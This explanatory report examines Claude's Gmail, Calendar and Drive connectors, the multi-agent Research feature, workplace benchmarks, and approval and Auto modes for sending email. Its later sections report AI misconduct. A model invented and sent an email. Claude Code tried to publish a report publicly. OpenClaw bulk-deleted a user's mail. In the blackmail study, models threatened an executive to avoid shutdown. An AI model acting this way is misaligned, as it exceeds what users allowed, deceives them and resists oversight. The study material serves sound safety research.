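The closest published tests use simulated mailboxes and workplaces, where researchers know the right answers, rather than Claude's Google connectors. A good test of Priya's request would make the model find the material itself. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) criticizes earlier tests for giving models the necessary files, because the models then don't have to search and filter a large collection.

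*Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025) tests models on tasks that require chains of searches. In one task, the model has to find a product's requirements document, identify its author, trace the related discussion through Slack and meeting transcripts, work out who gave feedback, and look up those people's employee IDs. *DRBench* (2025) spreads the relevant facts across emails, slides, chats and spreadsheets, and also requires the model to search the public web.

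Long chains are difficult because an early mistake affects every later step. If Claude misses a meeting in Priya's calendar, it has no reason to look for that meeting's notes. As a rough illustration, if a model gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it would complete a five-step chain 59% of the time.

The most relevant scores come from *EmailBench*, by Singh, Uniyal and colleagues at Microsoft (2026). The researchers built a fictional office inspired by the public archive of emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. It had 65 messages, 15 calendar events, 15 contacts and 10 to-do items. They gave eight model configurations 46 tools and 206 tasks, such as calculating what share of each sender's messages was unread. A model could take up to 15 turns on a task. The researchers graded the results by combining automatic checks with a language model's judgment.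 To pass, a model had to earn at least half the available score and meet every check marked as critical.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the most tasks, 33.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 29.6%. OpenAI's models completed between 20.9% and 28.2%. Although 99.7% of Sonnet's tool calls ran without an error, a call that runs correctly can still retrieve the wrong messages, or the model can stop before it finishes the task.

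| Type of task | Sonnet 4.5 passed |
|---|---|
| Organizing folders | 8 of 9 |
| Writing messages | 11 of 15 |
| Reading messages | 14 of 39 |
| Coordinating several steps | 3 of 17 |
| Reading the calendar | 1 of 12 |

Priya's request falls mostly into the weaker categories. It also crosses several services, and Sonnet's pass rate fell from 37.7% on tasks involving one area, such as messages, to 16.7% on tasks involving three. Singh and colleagues caution that the two groups of tasks also differed in other ways.

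The exact percentages may be unreliable, partly because the researchers ran each configuration only once. Sonnet also passed only 11.8% of the tasks labeled basic but 42.1% of those labeled intermediate. It passed 48.1% of the 54 tasks that the researchers' setup did not fully support, for example because a tool was missing, but only 28.3% of the rest, which should have been easier. Grading may partly explain this. A larger share of the unsupported tasks were graded entirely by a language model, while nearly half of the automatic checks looked for particular text, so a correct answer in different words could fail.

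The two Claude models in *EmailBench* are also old. Anthropic released them in 2025 and removed Opus 4.1 from Claude in January 2026. *SlackBench* (2026) has results for a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on workplace chat and software projects. All the models in the table used their tools through MCP, as Claude does with Google's services.

| Model | Average *SlackBench* score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.7 |
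| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 |

Claude appears to have improved considerably at this kind of work. More reasoning also helps, as Opus 4.7 scored 48.8 at low effort and 67.6 at high effort. Opus 5.5 scored 72.7 on *SlackBench*, but it might pass a smaller share of the *EmailBench* tasks. GPT-5.5, which was tested on both in different setups, scored 45.5 on *SlackBench* but only 27.7% on *EmailBench*. Email and calendar tasks may be harder, or the grading may be stricter.

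Evidence from real mailboxes is mostly anecdotal. In TechRadar's *I connected Claude to Gmail*, the journalist David Nield reported that Claude identified press releases quickly and accurately and added his "PR" label where it was missing. It also told him to answer a review request that he had already answered. Nield called such mistakes "few and far between" but did not count them. Claude could make the same mistake with Priya by listing a task she had already finished. Gmail's search tool includes sent messages by default, so Claude can find evidence that she has done it if it searches for it.

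## How the Research feature works

Research splits searching and reading among several agents, each with its own context window. Most public knowledge of the design comes from *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which Anthropic published on June 13, 2025, two months after launching the feature. Anthropic has since replaced the models it tested, so the article's results describe an early version of Research.

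### From a question to a cited report

A lead agent first analyzes the question and makes a plan. It saves the plan to a memory outside its context window, because the 2025 system cut text from the window once it passed 200,000 tokens and could have lost the plan during a long task.

The lead agent then starts subagents, usually three to five at once, and gives each one part of the task. Each assignment covers what to find, which tools and sources to use, where the subagent's part ends and what form the answer should take.

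A subagent runs a search, evaluates the results, looks for gaps and writes the next query, repeating these steps until it has enough information. It often runs three or more tool calls at once. It then sends a summary of its findings to the lead agent, which combines the findings from all subagents and decides whether to stop or start another round, with new subagents if necessary. Finally, a separate citation agent finds the places in the documents that support each claim in the report.

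Anthropic describes search as a form of compression. A subagent might read 50,000 tokens of web pages and return 1,000, so the lead agent can draw on far more material than would fit in its own context window. But the subagent may leave out something important, such as a footnote that changes the meaning of a figure, and the lead agent would have no sign of the omission. For large results such as reports or code, Anthropic suggests having subagents save their work to files and give the lead agent a reference, so that no information is lost in summarizing.

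In the 2025 system, the lead agent waited for every subagent in a group to finish before it continued, so one slow search could hold up the whole task. While it waited, the lead agent could not redirect a subagent, and the subagents could not coordinate with each other.

### The board-member example

Anthropic illustrates the benefits of the multi-agent system with a request to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find the answer. The multi-agent system divided the job among subagents and found the correct answer.

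Anthropic did not publish how the work was split, but a rough calculation shows why splitting it helps. *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, a blog post by theaiengineer, puts the number of companies at 65. The lead agent needs a list of them before it can divide the work. According to prompts quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, Anthropic tells the lead agent to do such quick preliminary work itself and leave extensive searching to the subagents. The lead agent could then give five subagents 13 companies each and ask for the current directors' names from the companies' own websites.

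Suppose an agent has to read two pages of 2,000 tokens for each company. A single agent would have to take in:

65 × 2 × 2,000 = 260,000 tokens

A total of 260,000 tokens exceeds the 200,000 at which the 2025 system began to cut text. If five subagents divided the reading equally, each would read 52,000 tokens. If each then returned a table of 2,000 tokens, the lead agent would receive 10,000. The system would still read all 260,000 tokens, and it would use more for planning and assignments.

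Working in parallel also saves time. If each of the 65 companies takes one search, a single agent searching one company at a time needs 65 rounds. Five subagents working in parallel need 13, or five if each runs three searches at once. That is 92% fewer rounds. Similarly, Anthropic reports that introducing both kinds of parallel work cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries. Questions that are harder to split would save less time.

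This question is unusually easy to divide because finding one company's directors does not depend on finding another's. The lead agent can also check for omissions by counting the companies in the tables. A question about which directors had clashed over strategy would be harder to divide, because the evidence might be scattered across interviews, filings and news reports that make sense only when read together.

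### A question that spans the web and a mailbox

Suppose Priya now has to decide whether to keep the packaging supplier to whom she sent the revised contract. She turns on Research and asks: "Should we renew? Check our emails and the contract, and compare the price with two competitors." The lead agent might divide the question like this:

| Subagent | Where it searches | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
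| Supplier history | Gmail | Late deliveries, complaints and price changes |
| Current terms | Drive and Calendar | Prices, quantities and the renewal date |
| Alternatives | The web | Competitors' prices and minimum orders |

If all three start together, the web subagent may bring back prices for the wrong product, because it needs the size and number of boxes Priya's company buys, which are in the contract. The lead agent would do better to read the contract before writing the web assignment. A second round of searches can also follow up on what the first round found. If an email mentions that the supplier is closing a warehouse, the lead agent can have a subagent look for news about it.

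Each subagent also has to search in the right place. Anthropic notes that an agent cannot succeed by searching the web for information that exists only in Slack. It therefore prompts agents to review all the available tools first and to prefer specialized tools to general ones. This does not always work. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* still addresses Research tasks that ignore a user's connected Google documents. As with ordinary searches, it advises users to name the source.

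Research requires web search to be on, even for questions about the user's own files. Combining private email with outside web pages gives attackers a possible way to steal data.

Anthropic's *When should I use web search, extended thinking, and Research?* recommends Research for jobs that need five or more tool calls over one to three minutes, and ordinary web search for questions that need only one or two. Priya's earlier request for her action items qualifies, since it would likely have taken about 20 calls, and Anthropic suggests Research for finding action items in a calendar and email. But there would have been little work to divide among several agents, because her notes and emails came to only about 28,000 tokens and the search for notes depended on the calendar.

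### How much the extra agents help

A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test.

This is a relative improvement, and Anthropic did not publish the two scores behind it. If the maximum score was 100, the single agent scored at most 52.6 (100 ÷ 1.902), which left a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic adds that the multi-agent system did especially well on questions with many independent parts, like the one about board members.

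Anthropic does not say whether it gave both systems the same number of tokens, but its other figures suggest that it did not. A single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. At those rates, the multi-agent system would have used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic attributes most of the benefit of multi-agent systems to this extra token use. The 90.2% therefore measures the combined effect of the design and the extra tokens. A fairer test of the design would have let the single agent work longer or make several attempts until it had used as many tokens as the multi-agent system.

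In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores between cases. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised the figure to 95%. This is a correlation, and it depends on which cases the analysis included. If they differed greatly in token use but little in model quality, token use would look more important. Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

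A later paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tried to separate the effect of the design from the effect of the amount of computation. It compared one agent with four ways of organizing several, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the same tools and prompts. It also matched the maximum total number of steps, so each agent in a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone. The arrangement most like Research has a lead agent that directs subagents and checks their work.

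| Test | Type of task | One agent's score | Change with a lead agent and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative, like Anthropic's 90.2%. On the finance test, the average score rose from 34.9% to 63.1% because subagents could look into different aspects of a company at once. On PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. One agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. A team assigned recipe research and inventory checks to separate agents, though neither task needed its own agent.

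The web result is the most surprising for Research. With the number of steps matched, a lead agent with subagents did almost exactly as well as a single agent. A team whose members exchanged findings directly did 9.2% better than a single agent, while a team that combined its members' answers without checking them did 35% worse. Some review of the subagents' work therefore seems essential. Research has a lead agent to review that work, but in the 2025 design the subagents could not exchange findings.

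The office result may be more relevant to a mailbox. Kim and colleagues found that coordination added more overhead on tasks with many tools, such as a set of business tasks with 16. Claude's Gmail connector alone has 24. They also found that extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent scored above about 45%, although the web test shows that a score below that level does not guarantee a gain.

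The budgets were less closely matched than they may appear. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues reported matched averages for reasoning tokens but described no fixed token limit for each task. Teams with a lead agent averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. If the extra turns gave the teams an advantage, the web result is even less favorable to them, and part of their gain in finance may come from the additional work.

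The token budgets in that experiment were also small, averaging about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. A Research task can use far more, and a team is useful partly because it can use many tokens quickly. The results do not rule out that a team benefits Research, but they suggest that much of the benefit comes from the larger budget.

### Why one agent can be enough

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, offer a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent could read, and M the messages that pass between the agents in a team. The messages are made from C, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than C does:

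I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. A single agent with all the information could always write the same summaries as the team and reach the same answer, so it should do at least as well if it uses that information perfectly.

Real models, however, can overlook relevant passages in a long or cluttered context, and in 2025 some material did not fit into Claude's window at all. Tran and Kiela accept that a team of agents can outperform a single agent under these conditions. In the board-member example, a single agent would have lost some of the pages before it finished, so the theoretical guarantee would not have applied. Priya's notes and emails are much closer to the ideal case.

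Tran and Kiela used questions that require several linked facts and limited the tokens a system could spend on reasoning. With a budget of 500 tokens, one agent answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average. A team of agents that divided the question into parallel subtasks, as Research does, answered 34.2%. With only 100 tokens, the team did better, at 32.2% against 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela note that neither approach could reason usefully with so few. At every larger budget, the single agent came first or statistically tied for first. But it answered each question in a single pass, without running searches, so the experiment tests reasoning more than research.

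As models improve, extra agents may also add less. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, Anthropic reported that the best single-agent setup solved 83.73% of BrowseComp and a multi-agent system solved 86.57%. The multi-agent system therefore solved about one in six of the problems that the single agent failed. Both figures are corrected scores, which Anthropic lowered slightly after finding more cases in which Claude reached an answer in an unintended way.

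The gap of less than three percentage points is hard to compare with the 90.2% figure because they come from different tests. BrowseComp questions require finding obscure facts, while Anthropic's internal test may have included more questions that are easy to split into parts. Still, a single agent that solves more than four-fifths of the problems leaves a team of agents much less room for improvement than Opus 4 did in 2025.

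### What a Research task costs

Multi-agent systems use many tokens, so Anthropic recommends them only for tasks valuable enough to justify the expense. Subscribers do not pay for each token, but Research counts toward the same usage limits as their ordinary conversations and can use them up faster.

*Claude.AI Pro Plan quotas too small for deep research* (Angel, 2026) describes one user's attempts to run Research on the $20-a-month Pro plan. Angel asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to research a merger between two energy companies, but the task hit his usage limit before it finished. A few hours later, he ran the same prompt again with no other connectors. Claude completed the report, using 236 sources and 56% of his allowance for the session, which left too little for a second task of that size. Angel suggested that Claude should start to wrap up when the allowance runs low. One user's experience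 doesn't establish typical usage, and Anthropic may have changed the limits since May 2026.

For Priya, the supplier question might be worth half a session. Her weekly list of action items probably isn't.

### Early failures and how Anthropic fixed them

Anthropic reports that the agents in early versions of Research started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist and distracted each other with too many updates. The company dealt with these problems mainly by rewriting the prompts.

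Anthropic gave the lead agent rules for how much effort to use, so that the system wouldn't do too much work on easy questions. A simple factual question gets one agent and three to ten tool calls. A direct comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might use more than ten subagents. Priya's supplier question would probably count as a comparison and take 20 to 60 calls.

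Vague assignments also wasted effort. When the lead agent told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the 2021 car chip shortage while two others both researched 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded by requiring the detailed assignments described above. In a mailbox, an assignment such as "look into the supplier" could lead two subagents to read the same threads while neither opened the contract.

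Subagents also tended to write long, specific queries that returned few results. Anthropic prompted them to start with short, broad queries and narrow the search after seeing what was available. This should help in Gmail too, where a long list of required words can exclude the message the user wants.

If a tool's description is misleading, an agent may choose the wrong tool or use the right one badly. Anthropic built an agent that tried out a flawed tool dozens of times and then rewrote its description. Agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time because they avoided most of the earlier mistakes. Anthropic does not say whether it tested the Gmail or Calendar tools this way.

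Because a long task has more chances to fail, Anthropic built Research to resume from the point of an error instead of starting again. It also found that an agent told about a failing tool could often work around the problem. When users complained that Research had missed "obvious information", Anthropic at first could not tell whether the cause was a bad query, a poor source or a broken tool. To find the cause, it began recording the agents' decisions, without monitoring the contents of conversations.

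Anthropic describes what went wrong and what it changed, but it gives no before-and-after scores for most of these fixes, so its account is weaker evidence of how often the same failures still happen.

### Whether the citations can be trusted

Anthropic has published more about citations in Research than about those in ordinary chat. In its 2025 account, Anthropic overstates how reliable the Research citations are by writing that the citation agent ensures every claim has a proper source. Anthropic also grades the reports on whether the cited sources match the claims, which would be unnecessary if they always did.

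Because the citation agent adds citations to a report that is already written, it may cite a passage that resembles a claim without quite supporting it. But it also works from the original documents, so it could catch a subagent's incorrect summary. Anthropic does not explain what happens when the agent finds no support for a claim.

Anthropic started testing Research with about 20 questions based on real use. A set this small can reveal a large improvement. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt change that might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, or ten more correct answers. Small improvements are hard to detect reliably because each question is worth five percentage points.

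To grade reports in larger numbers, Anthropic used a language model that judged whether each report's claims matched the sources, the citations matched the claims, the report covered everything the user asked for, it relied on good sources, and the agents used their tools sensibly. Anthropic tried several judges for the different parts but found that one judge with a single prompt gave the most consistent results and agreed best with people.

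People caught a problem that the automated tests had missed. Early versions of Research consistently chose content farms (websites that mass-produce articles to rank highly in search results) over better sources such as academic papers and personal blogs. A report based on content farms can have accurate citations, because each link leads to a page that makes the claim. Anthropic says that adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped.

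Old emails create a similar problem. If a Research report lists Priya's supplier's price as 40 cents a box and cites an email from March, the citation may be correct even though the supplier raised the price in September, so she has to check the email's date as well as its wording.

Outside researchers have also begun to grade citations separately. *DRACO* (2026), a test whose data the AI search company Perplexity hosts, scores research reports on factual accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation, and citation quality, using criteria written for each task. Separate scores are useful because a report can cite the wrong source for a true statement or correctly cite a source that is itself wrong. BrowseComp cannot reveal either problem because it tests whether an agent finds the answer, not how well it sources a full report.

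Priya can't work out an error rate for the citations in her reports from this evidence, because Anthropic's 2025 account includes no score for citation accuracy and its BrowseComp test of Opus 4.6 did not involve searching a mailbox. Anthropic advises web search users to check cited sources against each other and to rely on authoritative ones for critical decisions. It also warns that some links may not work.

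### Research in late 2026

In May 2025, soon after the launch, Anthropic added an advanced mode to Research that could work for up to 45 minutes and search other connected services as well as Google Workspace and the web. At the same time, it gave ordinary web search what it called "light Research functionality", which let Claude adjust the depth of a search to the question. Willison said it was unclear how much of the full feature this included. By June 2026, Research was available on all paid plans, including Pro.

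The technical reasons for using subagents have also weakened. The 200,000-token limit shaped the 2025 design, but Claude's context window has since grown well beyond it. Anthropic sets a budget of three million tokens per task in its 2026 instructions for reproducing its search benchmarks. Claude also runs searches in a code environment that keeps the raw results out of the conversation. One agent can therefore do some of the filtering that subagents did in 2025, but it is still slower than a team on a question with 65 independent parts.

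Anthropic has also made subagents available outside Research. Its *Cowork, a research preview* gives the example of a user who is considering four vendors and has a subagent research each one's prices, support and integrations. In *The Claude Cowork product guide* (2026), Anthropic says Cowork cites the files and messages it used. On September 16, 2026, Anthropic began bringing all of Cowork's abilities into ordinary conversations, starting with individual subscribers. Priya could now ask Claude her supplier question without turning on Research and might still get several agents working in parallel.

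Research is still a separate feature. Anthropic's help center lists an article on it alongside articles on much newer products, and the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* treats it separately when explaining approvals. Users can now set a connector tool to "Always ask", so that Claude requests permission before every use, but Research does not fully support this setting yet. Claude may therefore open a user's email during a Research task without asking, even with the setting on.

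Research may have changed since 2025. Anthropic's current help pages describe linked searches and cited answers but do not mention a lead agent, a citation agent or the number of subagents. The company's release notes have no entry about Research between mid-October 2025 and mid-November 2026, but the notes are incomplete.

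## How Claude sends email and changes files and appointments

If Claude misreads an email during a search, Priya can check the answer before she acts on it, but if Claude sends an email with the same mistake, the mistake reaches someone else. The harm depends on whether she can reverse what Claude did and whether anyone reviewed it first.

### What Claude can change

Besides writing and sending email, Claude can label messages, edit an appointment's guest list, accept or decline invitations, and upload files or create folders in Drive. The table lists Claude's main actions from easiest to hardest to undo.

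| Action | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting an email | Delete the draft | Nothing |
| Labeling an email | Remove the label | Nothing |
| Trashing a Drive file | Restore it, normally within 30 days | Nothing, if the user notices in time |
| Editing a document | Restore an earlier version | Colleagues may have used the wrong text |
| Changing an appointment | Change it back | Guests may have made other plans |
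| Sharing a file | Withdraw access | The recipient may have kept a copy |
| Sending an email | No reliable way | The recipient has the message |

Gmail's "Undo" button works for at most 30 seconds after a person sends a message, and someone working in Claude may not have Gmail open to press it.

Claude can accidentally share a file by moving it, because a file in a shared Drive folder usually becomes available to everyone who can open the folder. If Priya asks Claude to tidy her Drive and it puts a salary spreadsheet in the team's folder, it has shared the spreadsheet with the team. Moving the file back does not undo this if a colleague has already opened it.

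Live editing risks a person and Claude changing the same paragraph at once. Anthropic says Claude re-reads the current content before each change, but still advises users to check the result when several people are editing the file.

For email, the safest arrangement is for the model to write only drafts. In Google's example for its own Gmail server, the user asks for a message approving a marketing plan, the model creates a draft, and the user reviews it and sends it from Gmail. Claude's connector can also send email itself. Anthropic's guide still called the connector read-only in late October 2026, so a user who relied on it would have learned otherwise only from Google's consent screen or from a sent message.

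### Whether Claude asks before it sends

Claude gained the ability to send Gmail messages in August 2026. By default, it asks for approval before sending an email the user has requested, but an optional setting lets it send without asking. Headlines presented that setting as the normal behavior. Schoon's headline said Claude could send email "even without your approval", and TechRadar's said it could do so "without asking for permission", though both articles explained that Claude asks by default.

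Many people who replied to Anthropic's announcement on X were still worried. TechRadar quoted one who wrote that "the hard part is the apology email it sends next". *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks*, an entry in the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents, classed the feature as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported any harm. An AI system wrote the entry within days of the launch, and the entry does not represent the OECD's official view, so it is weak evidence of how often things have gone wrong since.

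On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automated check, so Claude can send an email without asking unless the check flags it as risky or the user's organization requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

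By late November, the rollout also covered the Ultra plan but was still in progress. Most Enterprise users still start in Manual mode, in which Claude asks for permission, as does anyone who last chose Manual in the same browser or app. Anthropic's list of plans getting the new default does not include free accounts. Claude may therefore behave differently for two people with the same connector. The quickest way to check which mode applies is the permission setting in the message box.

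When the model calls a tool to reply to a client, for example, Claude's software combines this mode with a separate permission for that tool to determine what happens to the email. According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, tools that only read start at "Always allow", while tools that write or delete start at "Needs approval". Cowork also has a third mode, Skip, which runs almost everything.

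| Permission for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs, usually with no automated check | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless the check flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Does not run | Does not run | Does not run |

In Auto mode, a tool set to "Always allow" skips both the prompt and the automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. Suppose Priya got tired of prompts in September and chose "Always allow" for replies. If her account has since moved to Auto mode, her replies may go out without any review, and she would have more protection if she hadn't changed the setting.

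"Always ask" is the setting for someone who wants to see every message. Anthropic itself suggests it for tools that send email, but it has several gaps:

- It is still rolling out, so some users don't have it.
- It covers one tool at a time. Gmail's send_message, reply and forward are separate tools, so Priya would have to change all three.
- If she later picks "Always allow" for the tool or its group, even on her phone, that choice overrides it.
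- Her answer replaces the automated check for that tool, so she becomes the only reviewer.

Scheduled tasks make approval harder, because Claude may run them when the user is asleep. If Priya has Claude email a reminder to late-paying clients every Friday, the task may wait for her approval or finish without sending anything. She can avoid this by choosing "Allow for all scheduled runs", but then she approves messages before Claude has written them, and some may go to clients who have since paid.

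Anthropic's advice does not fit well with its new default. Anthropic tells users to stay close and review what Claude does, or consider Manual mode, for work with real consequences, such as "messages sent as you". Every email Claude sends through the Gmail connector is such a message.

The add-on that opens inside Docs, Sheets and Slides has two modes. In "Ask before edits", the default, Claude shows each change as a card with a summary and waits for approval. In "Accept all edits", it works through the task without stopping. For larger rewrites in Docs, Claude can also propose suggestions that highlight the passage each one would change, and the user applies or dismisses them one by one. These are easier to judge than a summary, because a card that reads "Updated the Q3 totals" could be accurate and still not show that Claude left a row out of the sum.

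### What an organization or Google can require

An owner of a Team or Enterprise account can restrict Claude in ways that members cannot undo. The strictest option, available on both plans, is to block a tool such as send_message for everyone.

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes two further settings for a company that does want Claude to send email. The first controls whether members may let writing tools run without approval in every task. It is off by default, and while it is off, Claude ignores any "Always allow" choices members saved earlier for those tools. The second controls whether members can use Auto mode, and it is on by default.

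These defaults conflict on a Team plan where the owner has changed neither. With the first setting off, members are meant to approve a reply before Claude sends it, but Auto mode is designed to send it without asking. Anthropic's general rule is that an organization's approval requirement overrides Auto mode, which suggests that Claude would ask. But Anthropic does not specify whether leaving the first setting off counts as such a requirement. An owner who needs to be certain can turn Auto mode off or block the sending tools.

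The approval also applies to a task, and not necessarily to each message in it. If Priya asks Claude to answer ten clients in one task, Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether she would see ten approval prompts or one.

As a second checkpoint, Google's Workspace servers can respond to a sensitive call from an AI application with a confirmation form instead of carrying out the call at once. This check would not depend on Claude's mode, but the application still has to show the form to the user. Google's setup guide does not list which calls count as sensitive. The guide also covers connections that developers set up themselves, so people using Claude's ready-made Gmail connector may never see such a form.

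### A reply with an invented price

Suppose Priya's company sells gift boxes, and a hotel writes to ask what 500 of them would cost. Priya tells Claude to answer. Claude searches Drive and finds a price list that gives $12 a box for orders of 250 and $10 a box for orders of 1,000, but no price for 500. Claude writes a friendly reply that offers the boxes at $11 each.

Priya's manager sets prices for orders of that size, and would have charged $11.60. If the company honors the offer, it loses:

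500 × ($11.60 − $11.00) = $300

If Priya is in Manual mode, Claude asks before it sends the email, so she can check the hotel's name, the address and the tone. She would notice a price of $110 or a promise to deliver tomorrow. But $11 falls between two prices she knows, and the email doesn't show whether Claude found that number or made it up. To catch the error, she would have to open the price list and see that the entry isn't there.

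Omissions are even harder to spot. If the hotel asked about delivery dates in a second email that Claude never opened, the reply will seem complete. Forwarding adds another risk because the message includes the earlier correspondence. Priya might approve Claude's two-line note to the hotel without scrolling down to her colleagues' discussion of what the boxes cost to make. One person TechRadar quoted feared this kind of exposure.

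In Auto mode, the reply would probably go out without a prompt. Anthropic describes the automated check as a safety review that looks for problems such as data theft and hidden instructions. Priya asked for a reply to this client, and it includes a price because the client wanted one, so there is no obvious reason for the check to stop it.

To make the mistake easier to see, Priya could ask Claude to write a draft first, list the source of every figure in the chat, and leave a blank where the price list has no entry. She can check a link faster than she can search for the price herself. Tom's Guide also recommends a trial run to see whether Claude's messages sound as if a chatbot wrote them, a problem that approval settings can't fix.

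### How carefully people review requests

An approval prompt only helps if the user reads it. The best evidence on whether users do comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence that they don't read the prompts, because most of the commands were probably safe. So Anthropic also ran an experiment.

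The 1,053 participants were professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 | Share |
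|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated check | 937 | 89% |

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17% early on but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate did not change.

The testers stopped only six commands that the check allowed, so the two together would have caught 943 (89.6%) and missed the other 110.

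People might do better with their own email than the testers did with commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything they cared about, while Priya knows her client and will have to deal with the consequences. An email is also easier to read than a shell command. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A draft reply may be more like a plan, because it has a purpose and an argument that the user can disagree with. Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to show that fewer prompts are safe, also tested commands that were clearly dangerous. The $11 price is a different kind of error, and Priya could easily be better than the automated check at catching it, since she might know the right price, which the automated check would not have.

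The decline over a long session probably does carry over. In Manual mode, Claude asks before it creates a label, marks a message as spam or sends an email. If Priya has it sort her inbox, she might click through dozens of trivial requests before she reaches the one reply that matters. She could set the labeling tools to "Always allow" and keep the prompts for sending, which would give her fewer requests and more reason to read each one.

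### When the model does more than the user asked

Priya had at least asked for the hotel email, but a model can also take a step that nobody requested, often because the step it was supposed to take has failed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests in which the model operated a computer through its screen. When testers asked it to forward an email that was not in the inbox, it sometimes wrote the email itself from invented details and sent it. Anthropic has since released several more Opus models.

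Anthropic describes a similar case from its own offices. When Claude Code failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check stopped it and asked the employee what to do. The equivalent in Workspace might be a model that can't share a file with a client, after the file's owner deliberately restricted access, and emails the client a copy instead.

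Anthropic has measured how often Claude Code does serious harm that the user did not explicitly request, meaning harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. It had a model regrade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. All the sessions came from users who had agreed to the use of their data.

| How the session handled approvals | Flagged sessions with serious, unrequested harm |
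|---|---|
| The user approved actions | 6.3% |
| Auto mode | 2.4% |

These figures are shares of sessions that already looked suspicious, so the rate across all sessions should be far lower. Users also chose their own mode, which could explain part of the difference if they kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Neither figure estimates how often Claude sends unwanted email, which involves other tools and other kinds of harm.

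The best-known accident with a mailbox involved a different product, the open-source agent OpenClaw. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that OpenClaw, running on her own computer, had started deleting her email in bulk. She had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval, and the same routine had worked on a small test inbox. By her account, her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its earlier conversation to make room, and it lost her instruction to wait. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

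Yue's instruction was part of a conversation that got shortened. Claude also summarizes long chats, so if Priya types "never send anything without asking me", that instruction works only if every summary keeps it and the model follows it. A tool set to "Blocked" stays blocked even if a summary drops her instruction.

### The blackmail experiment

The most widely reported evidence of a model misusing email comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several companies. Anthropic published it in June 2025, before any of these features existed, when Claude's Gmail connector could only read mail. The researchers gave each model control of a fictional company's email system and the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model read in the company's mail that an executive named Kyle Johnson was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that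 day and replace it with a system that had a different goal. The model could then send whatever messages it chose.

Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless Johnson canceled the shutdown.

| Model | Runs that ended in blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Direct instructions not to do this kind of thing reduced the rate but did not bring it to zero.

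Critics objected that the scenario was contrived, and Anthropic conceded much of this in the study. The researchers had put a threat and a means of blackmail together in a small set of emails and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. A model trained on fiction might well assume that the affair was there for it to use. Anthropic also said it knew of no case of such behavior in real use. The percentages come from a situation built to provoke the models, so they don't measure how likely an assistant is to blackmail its user.

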